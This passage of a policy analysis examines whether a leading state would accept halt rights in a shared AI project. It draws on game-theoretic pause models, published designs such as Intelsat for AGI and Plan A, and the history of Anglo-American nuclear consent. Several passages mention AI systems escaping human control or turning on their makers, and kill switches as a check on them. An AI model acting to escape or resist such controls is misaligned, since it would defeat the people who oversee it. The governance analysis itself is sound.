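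A leader would be less able to count on recovering from a halt if AI progress compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress implies superintelligence within a year. On that forecast, a three-month halt would take up a quarter of the time left. A confident leader would find that intolerable, though a frightened one might want a longer halt.

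### A rival inside the project

If the project bars its members from frontier training elsewhere, a halt should leave their relative positions unchanged unless one of them runs a secret programme. Gan studies this danger in a pause agreement between two states, with the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario as the main example. Both states stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to pass the leader's frozen models. After a year of pause it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, although the visible gap would not have changed.

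This leaves the leader less and less time to discover the cheating and restart. In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If the other side catches it in time, an open race follows and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the other side has about a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, and reaching that chance takes more monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks. Neither state will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from restraint over an open race. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, 1.5 is enough only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below this level at month 18.9, and from then on at least one state would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

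| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot hold at all |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the leader's level of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

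The example stops applying at a date of 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheater could catch up.

Gan chose most of these inputs for illustration, including the payoffs, the price of monitoring, and the 12 months the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. Gan writes that there is no evidence on which to base the values placed on survival and strategic control. Some of the physical inputs also look doubtful. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, which would give the states more time. If the follower had one-seventh of the leader's computing power, they would have much less time, and the pause could hold only until about month four. In every variation that leaves some time to respond at the start, that time shrinks as the pause goes on, so this trend is better supported than the specific dates.

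A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a low standard, since about two out of three attempts to cheat would go undetected. A cautious leader might want to catch nine out of ten. With Gan's numbers, neither state would pay for that, even on the first day, unless monitoring cost well under a third of the assumed price.

Most of the differences between a shared project and this agreement make a halt more dangerous for the leader. In Gan's model, each state can restart alone as soon as it discovers cheating, and that threat deters cheating. Under a unilateral halt right, a rival could order a halt, cheat at home, and then refuse to lift the halt. The leader could respond only by breaking the treaty, so it would want every halt to lapse automatically if inspectors found a secret programme. Even an honest vote on restarting would take time, and a two-month delay brings the last workable date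 forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

Sharing the work also removes the leader's head start. Members would presumably have access to the same models, so a rival that trained secretly would start level with the leader and move ahead at once. The pause could then hold only if a small secret lead were not decisive. Gan finds that the pause could hold until month 12.4 if the rival needed a 12-month lead, and could not hold at all if six months were enough.

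However, a joint project might make monitoring cheaper. Members' inspectors would already be inside the shared data centres, and a rule requiring chips to go there would leave fewer at home. The inspectors would still have to search for hidden sites, which may account for most of the cost.

Gan's model has only two states, so it cannot show how many members should have to agree to a halt. Its states also do not use a halt as a bargaining tool. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers that possibility for chips that stop working unless members regularly renew their approval. If there are three blocs and renewal requires more than half of them, any two can collude to withhold approval until the third meets their demands. The leader's loss from such a halt would include whatever it conceded to end it.

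### Whether the leader would join at all

The same work on hardware guarantees includes a simple test of whether a state would enter a treaty on AI. It gives an equal agreement a value of 1, and gives both a catastrophe and defeat in the race a value of 0. A state prefers the agreement if

value of winning × chance that the race avoids catastrophe × chance of winning < 1

Suppose a leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values victory 1.5 times as much as the agreement. It would join only if it thought a race had more than about a 17 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If it valued victory twice as much as the agreement, the risk would have to exceed 37.5 per cent. If it valued victory less than 1.25 times as much, it would join even if it saw no risk of catastrophe.

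*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* correctly concludes that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join under plausible assumptions, but the margin is thin. The paper treats 1.5 as a reasonable upper limit for the value of victory and 10 per cent as a reasonable lower limit for the risk of catastrophe. At those limits, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so the leader would stay out.

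A laggard could change this by offering concessions, such as a larger share of the revenue, that raised the value of the agreement above 1.08. If the leader valued victory at 2 and saw a 10 per cent risk, racing would be worth 1.44, and the laggard would have to offer much more.

By contrast, giving the laggard a halt right increases what it must offer the leader to join. Suppose the prospect of strategic halts lowered the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 0.9. The laggard would then have to make up 0.18 instead of 0.08. For a laggard with little money or technology to offer, accepting a higher halt threshold may be the easiest concession.

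The test probably makes joining look too attractive, because it treats defeat by a rival state as no better than extinction. States would prefer defeat to destruction by AI, as the paper acknowledges. A leader that thought it could survive losing would value racing more and demand more to join.

### When the leader wants to stop too

A leader may itself think that the work has become too dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a frontrunner and a laggard would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is more likely to lose if the other races. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control costs both states *C*. With a winner-takes-all contest and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas reduce to two conditions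 for the frontrunner:

- If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner pauses when *C* ≥ 5.2*L* − 1.
- If the laggard races, the frontrunner pauses when *C* ≥ 19.7*L* − 1.

*L* is the laggard's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The laggard's conditions are the same, except that the frontrunner's chance of winning replaces *L*.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Both race | Middle range | Both pause |
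|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race, depending on trust | *C* above 8.9 |
| 80% | *C* below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.1: only the frontrunner pauses | *C* above 3.1 |
| 90% | *C* below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7: only the frontrunner pauses | *C* above 3.7 |

A frontrunner with an 80 per cent chance of winning would pause alongside the laggard even if it put the harm from losing control at only 0.04 times the value of winning. This is because a mutual pause leaves its odds unchanged. To pause while the laggard raced, it would have to put the harm at 2.9 times the value of winning. The laggard is harder to persuade because a mutual pause preserves its disadvantage, and it pauses only if the harm is above 3.1 times that value. The leader may therefore lose less than its rival from a halt that reliably stops everyone.

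A frontrunner with a 90 per cent chance of winning would pause for a wide range of costs at which the laggard would carry on, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". That frontrunner would have good reason to want a joint project with a halt right, as long as the right also stopped the laggard's work at home. Sharing the benefits would help too. If the winner's advantage fell by 30 per cent, a frontrunner with an 80 per cent chance of winning and its laggard would both pause once *C* exceeded 1.9 instead of 3.1.

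The game's simplifying assumptions make a pause look better than it otherwise would. Both states choose once, they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the contest resumes with the same odds after a mutual pause. A real halt might last long enough for the odds to change, as Gan's shrinking catch-up times suggest.

In Gan's simulations, how much the leader gains by pausing alone also depends on how long the follower's programme stays dangerous. The simulations start from the AI Futures Project's assumption that a single programme running at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the danger from both programmes ends when the first state finishes, a 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research cuts the risk from 80 per cent, when both states race, to 29 per cent. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause cuts the risk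 only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent. A leader who feared the second case would gain little by halting alone and would need its rival inside the project.

If the leader stops safety research as well as capability research for those 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers, the risk falls only to 71 per cent. A kill switch that cut off every chip would also interrupt much of the safety research, so a frightened leader might prefer a halt right that covered only the training of stronger models.

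Fear of catastrophe also makes a leader easier to exploit. If a race looks likely to end in catastrophe, the leader may prefer to keep waiting even after discovering that its rival has cheated. The rival can foresee this, so the threat to restart no longer deters it. Using the scenario's own risk figures, Gan finds that the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

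The leader loses least from a halt if the project has no serious competitor and members can verify that nobody is training frontier models elsewhere. These conditions are close to those under which the leader, in the payoff model, accepts a unilateral halt right for every member.

The leader might also want the right for itself. If it hosts all the data centres, it can already stop the work by switching them off, so a legal right would add little. But if other members host some of the machines and a halt takes four votes out of ten, the leader might be unable to stop a training run it considers dangerous. A unilateral right would let it do so, and in return it might accept other members having the same right. It would have to reconsider if a member could leave with copies of the models and start again at home, because the next halt would then give that member a chance to overtake the leader.

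## What published designs for shared AI development offer each state

Designers of a shared AI project have to guess what governments would sign, and their voting rules show those guesses most clearly. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the "Intelsat for AGI" plan for Forethought. He expects its specifics to be wrong, but it gives exact vote shares, so a reader can work out who could block which decisions. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, proposes a deal to regulate AI work that stays under national control, with no shared laboratory. The deal would let two rivals switch off each other's machines, and its critics have debated in some detail whether either would agree to that.

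### A vote the leader controls and a switch it does not

MacAskill's project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight would share 15 per cent, an average of just under 2 per cent each. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", which have agreed to stop training frontier models, and offers the remaining 23 per cent to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks the most likely alternative to the project is American domination of AI anyway.

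Most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five other founders to agree, including at least one of the four chipmaking countries, because it has only four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Any four founders could block a deployment, such as the four chipmaking countries or the four Five Eyes partners.

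MacAskill does not list stopping a training run among the major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably decide it. The United States could then order a halt by itself, but the other members, with at most 48 per cent of the votes, could not order one even if they all agreed.

The plan also puts kill switches in the data centres and gives the leaders of all nine founders access to them. MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone, or whether every leader would have access to the switches in every data centre. If a leader could act alone, a single founder could stop the machines, even though six must agree to deploy a model. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founders' territory, so a switch that worked only at home would give most founders little control over the project. A government would need to settle these points before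 signing, because they determine how many founders, from one to nine, it takes to halt the project.

The switches are meant for cases such as the United States seizing the data centres after the project had created AGI, so Washington might ask for a rule that founders may use them only in such cases. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a switch would work whatever the founder's motive, whether fear of an accident or desire for a larger share of the profits.

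If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, and this higher threshold would let four founders keep a stored model locked. The safeguard would probably give founders less control over a training run already in progress, which is where a cautious state would most want to intervene.

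MacAskill ends with a plain-English draft treaty that omits both the kill switches and the rule that six founders must agree. Major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52 per cent and its eight partners 15 per cent between them, so the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If an average partner refused, the rest would have about 65 per cent, but the United States could replace that partner's votes with those of other countries that had bought equity.

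The partners' position would be weaker still if shares held by companies were not counted. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could deploy a model even if every other member objected. The founders' rule in the full plan would prevent this, but a cautious state that signed the draft as written might have neither a switch nor a veto.

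The draft contains one possible route to a halt. It requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to hold back development unless safety measures keep up with a model's abilities. Such a policy could specify in advance which test results would stop a training run, so no member would have to call for a halt at the time. Members would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt the policy, so the United States could block a strict one. The treaty is also interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States may have little need of its partners.

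### What the money buys

The plan offers the United States shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The eight partners would contribute at least 150 billion dollars to a run of that size, or about 19 billion each on average. This money would matter most to an American government that expected AI to be about as important as electricity. One that expected AI to start improving itself very fast would care less about the money but would have to take its partners' threats more seriously.

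Besides withholding chipmaking equipment, the partners could close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on it, or start an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before they approach Washington. This makes sense in the payoff model, where a serious rival project reduces the value of the leader's outside option. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what happened. The United States would keep that much control under the draft treaty, but it would have much less in a project that let New Zealand's prime minister turn off a data centre in Texas.

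Partners would pay a lot for a small share of the votes, a share of the profits, some influence, and the right to buy frontier chips. A country that stayed out and stopped its own frontier training would still get a small share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. These benefits are meant to discourage racing and theft, but they also make staying out more attractive to a cautious state, which could refuse to fund a project it thought reckless and still receive something. The state would give up control by staying out, and a kill switch would give a member much more control than 2 per cent of the votes.

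China could join only as a non-founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Taiwan is not a founder either, a choice meant to make Chinese membership more likely. If China bought all the equity on sale, it and the eight partners would together have 38 per cent of the votes, enough to block a deployment. But China would have no kill switch and no part of the encrypted weights, so only countries that already cooperate closely with the United States would have the power to halt.

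Even that may not be enough for the United States. In the payoff model with the original error rates, a nine-member project with unilateral halt rights is worth about 22 to the leader, compared with 25 for staying out, even though no member is hostile. Cheaper training runs and secure chips would have to make up the difference of about 3. They might well do so, so giving every founder a switch is a bold but not absurd guess about what the United States would accept.

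Other designs for a single project cover halting in less detail. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have a worldwide monopoly on building advanced AI. In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would use access to advanced chips to attract members. If an allied project with nine member states needed regular approval for its work, any one member could end that work under consensus, and any five could under majority rule. With votes weighted as MacAskill proposes, the United States could continue over the objections of the other eight.

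### Letting a rival switch off the machines

Plan A begins with an agreement between the United States and China to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that people lose control of the process. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, described the arrangement on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Each government would regulate its own companies, inspectors would check what the other side's computers were doing, and companies would publish their training methods. Other countries with large AI programmes or a place in the chip supply chain would join later.

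In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes a scenario with a mutual halt mechanism. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. A government that caught the other breaking the deal would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres, expecting to lose its own in return. The scenario's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

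*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a forerunner of the halt right that needs no treaty, in which states sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the United States already expects such sabotage, it gives up less by accepting a formal halt right, because its prospects of developing AI alone are worse than they look.

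*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains the odd choice of locations. It argues that a country could not hope to defend data centres next door to its rival, so if the deal collapsed, it would destroy them itself as it left, without any fighting. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, one side might keep its own, or neither might bother to destroy anything.

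Each side would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. In Davidson's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power, China has 20 per cent and everyone else has 45 per cent. The United States holds 80 per cent of the reserves, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent. If mutual destruction left only the reserves, the United States would go from having 1.75 times China's computing power to having ten times as much.

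A joint AI project could borrow this idea by having members agree beforehand on a division of chips that would preserve the leader's advantage if the project stopped for good. Much of the leader's reluctance comes from the fear that it would lose its lead in a halt. A lead in knowledge would be harder to restore. Under Plan A, Chinese companies would have read every American training method by then, and members of a joint project would presumably have shared the same models.

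The mechanism also penalises the state that halts, much as a charge for using an escape clause would. If China stopped the American data centres to win a trade concession, it could expect to lose its own. This protection would work poorly in a joint project with many members. The threat of retaliation would hardly restrain a small, cautious state with few data centres to lose, or a rival that had paid for little of the project and could manage without it.

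Smaller states get no halt right under Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which gives only his own opinion. In exchange for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems, and a share of the wealth. This might be generous, since by Davidson's figures countries other than the United States and China would go from about 12 per cent of the world's computing power to 45 per cent. The offer might delight a state that wanted growth, but a state that feared being overruled on safety would still have no way to stop anything.

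Alexander says that including these countries is not strictly necessary, because none could do much with AI alone. This is Gruber's argument about states that can go ahead without the rest, but it doesn't quite hold for the countries that would host the data centres. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses, quotes Kyle Corbitt's doubt that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if the reason was that Canada made a soft target for the United States. The survey does not describe this as an especially hard part of the plan, as long as the economics work out.

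### Whether anyone would use the right

Davidson is most worried that a government would not dare to destroy the other's data centres. If China found out that the United States was cheating, it would lose its own data centres by destroying the American ones, but both countries would keep theirs if it joined the race instead. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but here the same fear would lead China to leave the American data centres alone, which is what the United States would want.

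The damage would extend well beyond data centres. A country with its chip factories and robots intact could soon rebuild, so Plan A would let the rival destroy these too. Davidson concludes that by the later years of the deal, carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. He notes that the chip designer Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls, and he expects far greater pressure against mutual destruction. A later president might also not share the fear of AI that justified the threat.

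Governments would have little time to decide whether to halt. The deal holds back software improvements while the number of chips grows by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year when the deal began would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Ten governments could not vote on a halt that quickly. If a joint project kept adding chips during a long slowdown, it would need either a very low halt threshold or an automatic halt.

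As a possible fix, Davidson suggests highly reliable AI systems that would destroy the data centres of a country in breach without waiting for human approval. No vote would be needed. Governments would not be tempted to order a strategic halt, since the order would not be theirs to give, but there would also be no chance to correct a false alarm. A joint project could adopt a milder version in which certain test results pause a training run until the members have met. The responsible scaling policy in MacAskill's draft could do this.

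*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, raises nearly the opposite worry, that a government might use its halt right for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might decide that its economy depends less on AI chips than the American economy does, and destroy both countries' chips to gain a relative advantage. China might also fear that an unstable American president would destroy them on a whim. In practice, one person may control a state's halt right, so a partner has to consider that person's successors too.

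A government could reasonably hold both objections, fearing that its rival would abuse the right in an ordinary quarrel and that it would itself hesitate to use the right in an emergency. The reserves in cold storage partly address the fear of abuse, since China would end up with a tenth of the American computing power. But the essay also lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. How much of that lead would survive depends on what else the two sides destroyed.

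The essay adds that danger from AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Radar can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other can see them. A dangerous turn in AI research might show up only as a disagreement among experts. Each government would then suspect that any halt by the other was a pretext, so either might be afraid to order one.

A less destructive halt right would be easier to use. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. Academics notice that the resulting model seems smarter than its test scores suggest and alert American regulators. By the time the regulators make progress, other companies have probably copied the method, and no government wants a diplomatic fight over some missing details. Threatening to destroy data centres would not help here, but a member of a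 joint project who could suspend one training run for a month might well do so. The same member could also suspend the run to extract a favour, so a milder halt right would also be easier to abuse.

### Disagreements short of destruction

Plan A describes in detail how two governments could destroy each other's chips but says little about how they would settle a dispute before it reached that point. In a passage the essay quotes, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and China eventually agrees to a ban in both countries. Plan A predicts that practices will be banned everywhere once most nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

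The essay objects that governments sign agreements largely to replace this kind of confrontation with rules, as they did with the World Trade Organization's dispute system. A senior official would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the loss of a large part of the economy. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He or she also thought that open research and mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even without one. This is a fair defence of the plan as a way to reduce risk, but it does less to explain why Beijing or Washington would sign.

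The procedure may be missing because, as the essay suggests, any rule acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. With only two members, the halt threshold can only be one or two. A threshold of one lets either state stop the other's work at any time, while a threshold of two means neither can stop anything without the other's consent. There is no room for the compromise thresholds of two, three or four members out of ten, at which both the leader and the cautious state joined in the payoff model.

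Adding members would make room for compromise, but it could also give the new members the deciding votes between the two powers. According to the essay, China would be unlikely to accept a body in which several democracies had real votes, because they could outvote it. The United States seems equally unlikely to give the deciding vote to countries that had come to depend on Chinese trade. A high voting threshold for new restrictions might reassure both powers, but it would protect a state that wanted to continue development rather than one that wanted to halt it.

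Physically stopping AI work also becomes harder with a third power. Davidson imagines that Europe catches up, with some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop all of Europe's work by itself. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe might be working together. A joint project with shared data centres would avoid part of this problem if each member's switch covered all of them. If each switch covered only some, the members would need to work out how many of them had to act together to stop the work.

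### Which side would want the deal

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would want Plan A because it would otherwise lose. It describes the present situation as terrible for China and predicts that China's leaders will realise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. Alexander likewise says that a country losing a race gains from an enforced tie.

The critical essay questions whether China sees itself as losing. It estimates the American lead at about eight months and doubts that this would bring dominance, or that Chinese leaders would think so. A confident rising power might see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. The reply concedes that this would weaken China's motive but says it would strengthen the American one, because "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal".

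This reply is of limited help because China's interest in a deal falls as it catches up, while American interest rises, and nothing guarantees a moment when both are high enough. It also means that a leading state that feels secure is the hardest to bring in, so its terms matter most. Alexander explains that Plan A assumes a wise America and then tries to make everyone else behave realistically. The plan is therefore a serious attempt to work out what China would accept, but it is not evidence of what the United States, as the leading power, would require to join. Plan A puts the chance of its scenario, or something like it, at between 5 and 20 per cent.

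The designs do offer the United States reasons to sign. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo argued that nuclear weapons seldom endanger the country that owns them, whereas AI systems built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their makers. A president who controlled superintelligence could also end American democracy, which gives many Americans reason to want limits on their own country.

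How much that should count depends on how bad a race would be. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with ten well-managed years of Plan A and at 20 per cent with no slowdown. Suppose an American government accepts those figures, cares only about great futures, and is sure it would win a race. It should then sign even if the deal left it with as little as 21 per cent of what victory would bring, because 0.95 × 0.21 is about 0.20. If it instead put the chance without a slowdown at 80 per cent, it should sign only if it kept at least 84 per cent. Officials who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree widely about which halt rights are worth granting.

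Davidson also reports an estimated chance of about 50 per cent that a slowdown would break down or degrade badly within ten years. If a breakdown returned the United States to its original position, the 21 per cent would not change. If the extra chips made the renewed race more dangerous, cutting the chance of a great future from 20 to 10 per cent, the United States would need about 32 per cent. Davidson expects a breakdown to help China too, because by then it would have far more chips than now and would know all the published methods. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of losing control to AI by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

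*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, predicts that the US government would become mostly open to the plan but uncomfortable about losing some of its ability to dominate the world. It also finds no obvious formula for limiting robots that the two countries could agree on, and suggests leaving those limits out of the main deal. A joint project could likewise start with a halt right over a few dangerous kinds of training, and leave the rest until members had some experience of one another.

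### Agreements that begin with a stop

Some designs make a halt right almost unnecessary because they stop the dangerous work on the first day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids work towards superintelligence until somebody can do it safely, and it includes no joint laboratory. Because the restrictions apply from the start, the power to loosen them matters more than the power to halt work. The American and Chinese vetoes over quick decisions by the technical body help prevent such loosening.

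This suits a cautious state better than a switch does, because the state does not have to notice a danger in time or defy a powerful partner. The leading power gives up much more. The draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse. That argument would probably persuade only governments that already agree about the danger.

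Finke considers a similar limit on training, with China and the NATO countries as signatories. In the more favourable version, signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke does not rely on such keys and focuses instead on letting a state withdraw with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so signatories would have time to respond if a state outside the treaty started to catch up.

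A short notice period benefits the leading power most, since it can do well alone once it is free. It also limits the leader's risk in signing, because a halt it considered unjustified would bind it for four months at most. For a cautious state, the same clause means a halt may last only until a stronger signatory loses patience. Finke also considers letting a council of experts decide when to resume, which would take the decision away from governments with something to gain. But governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept, and Finke expects that prospect to make them less willing to sign.

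| Design | Intended members | Who can stop the work | What lets it go ahead | Reason offered for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, full plan | The United States and eight partners as founders; others, including China, can buy in | The United States by vote; perhaps any one founder by kill switch | For deployment, two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | United States: shared costs, talent and secure chips. Others: profits, influence and chips |
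| The same plan's draft treaty | The same | The United States by vote; the text has no kill switches | For deployment, two-thirds of votes | The same |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The United States and China; later, other states with almost no vote | Either power, over the other's data centres | National regulators, and bargaining when they disagree | Time to make AI safe; for China, a tie; for others, data centres and wealth |
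| MIRI researchers' draft agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Nobody needs to, as the work stops at the outset | Evidence that superintelligence would be safe | A race would be worse than losing the American lead |
| Finke's treaty | NATO countries and China | Nobody, beyond the limit set at the outset | Conditions that a new organisation sets later | Lower risk, with a way out at four months' notice |

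## Nuclear cooperation from 1943 to 1965: consent rights offered, refused and withdrawn

Governments negotiating over nuclear weapons faced choices similar to those over AI halt rights. In the two decades after 1943 the United States led in nuclear weapons, as it now leads in AI, and had to decide how much say to give allies, rivals and small states.

Most of the consent rights considered were over the use of nuclear weapons. A government with such a right could prevent a finished bomb from being dropped, but could not stop the factories from making more. The equivalent in a joint AI project is a veto over deploying a model. A halt right applies to development, so its nuclear equivalent would be a power to close the bomb factories.

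A partner's say over use constrains the leading power only when it wants to use the weapon, whereas a halt in development delays its progress from the first week. If the United States would not give an ally a say over use, it would probably have resisted a halt right even more. Even where it accepted a partner's say over use, it might have refused to let that partner stop development.

### Britain's veto over the American bomb

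Britain was ahead in atomic research in 1941, when President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort and London was slow to take it up. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British, decided they could manage alone, and stopped sharing most of what they learned. British officials estimated that for an independent programme, a uranium separation plant might cost 50 million pounds, a reactor might take five years, and the work would occupy 20,000 people in the middle of a war. They unanimously advised that Britain should first try again for American cooperation.

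Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms of nuclear cooperation in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain regained access to American research, though a joint committee would decide how much it learned about building large plants. In return, Churchill let the American president set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war.

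The joint committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Its job was to agree on a programme of work and allocate scarce materials, which might have given the British some ability to obstruct. But the agreement set no voting rule for the committee and left it under the governments' control, so Britain had no clear right to stop the American work.

Britain's leaders mainly wanted information, because they intended to have their own bomb after the war, so the consent clause was probably not why Britain joined. Still, caution gave them a reason to want the clause. According to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1947), Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, later explained that Britain had feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. Canada took part with a seat on the committee but no right of consent.

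Britain used its right once, when on 4 July 1945 its representative consented to the atomic bombing of Japan. The State Department's notes on the committee's papers confirm that the United States needed this consent. Both governments wanted to go ahead, so the episode is not evidence of whether Washington would have obeyed a refusal.

### What Britain got for giving it up

Roosevelt had not told Congress about the agreement. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off most exchange of atomic information with other countries. The legislators did not know that Britain had a veto, so the veto cannot have been their reason for cutting off the exchange.

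They found out on 12 May 1947, when Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson briefed the congressional committee on atomic energy. Two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged, according to *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1969), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. *The President and the Bomb* cautions that commission officials could alter that history's text, and Forrestal, then Secretary of Defense, recorded a calmer discussion when he met the two senators that November.

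A week before the briefing, the committee had learned that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain while American plants ran short. The two complaints soon merged. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper proposed that Britain give up its ore in return for financial help, and Hickenlooper called the agreement "intolerable". In November, Vandenberg told officials he would not accept even a duty to consult another country before using the bomb. He also warned that he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the negotiations failed. The State Department wanted to keep aid separate, but the British were short of money and knew that Congress might intervene.

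Britain was already willing to trade away its veto. Early in 1947, before the senators knew about the veto, the British diplomat Roger Makins told Acheson that he saw no objection to cancelling it as part of a larger settlement. Britain wanted technical information that would save time and money on its own programme. Its best bargaining asset was probably ore, because Britain had a stockpile of 3,250 tons of uranium and influence with Belgium and South Africa, which the Americans needed as suppliers.

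The three governments reached a settlement on 7 January 1948. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper Arneson wrote a few years later, gives the main terms. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and with it Britain's veto and the president's power over British commercial uses. The United States received all the Congo's ore for 1948 and 1949 and could draw on the British stockpile if it still ran short. Britain and Canada received information in nine areas, including health and safety and the design of some power reactors.

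Britain's gains were modest. One American commissioner, Lewis Strauss, feared that the nine areas amounted to an open-ended commitment, so the Americans insisted that the joint committee approve each topic separately. Arneson acknowledges that the United States then shared less than Britain would have liked, while it consistently received most of the ore. Britain gave up its veto at once, but the Americans controlled the release of information, which came in instalments. A cautious state that gave up its halt right in exchange for future access to AI models would also risk getting less than it hoped for.

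The senators' opposition is fairly strong evidence against a broad unilateral right. Vandenberg was not an isolationist, and Britain was America's closest ally and had never used the veto to obstruct anything. But the ore shortage makes it hard to tell how much the veto mattered by itself, and Britain might have kept the veto longer if it had cared more about keeping it.

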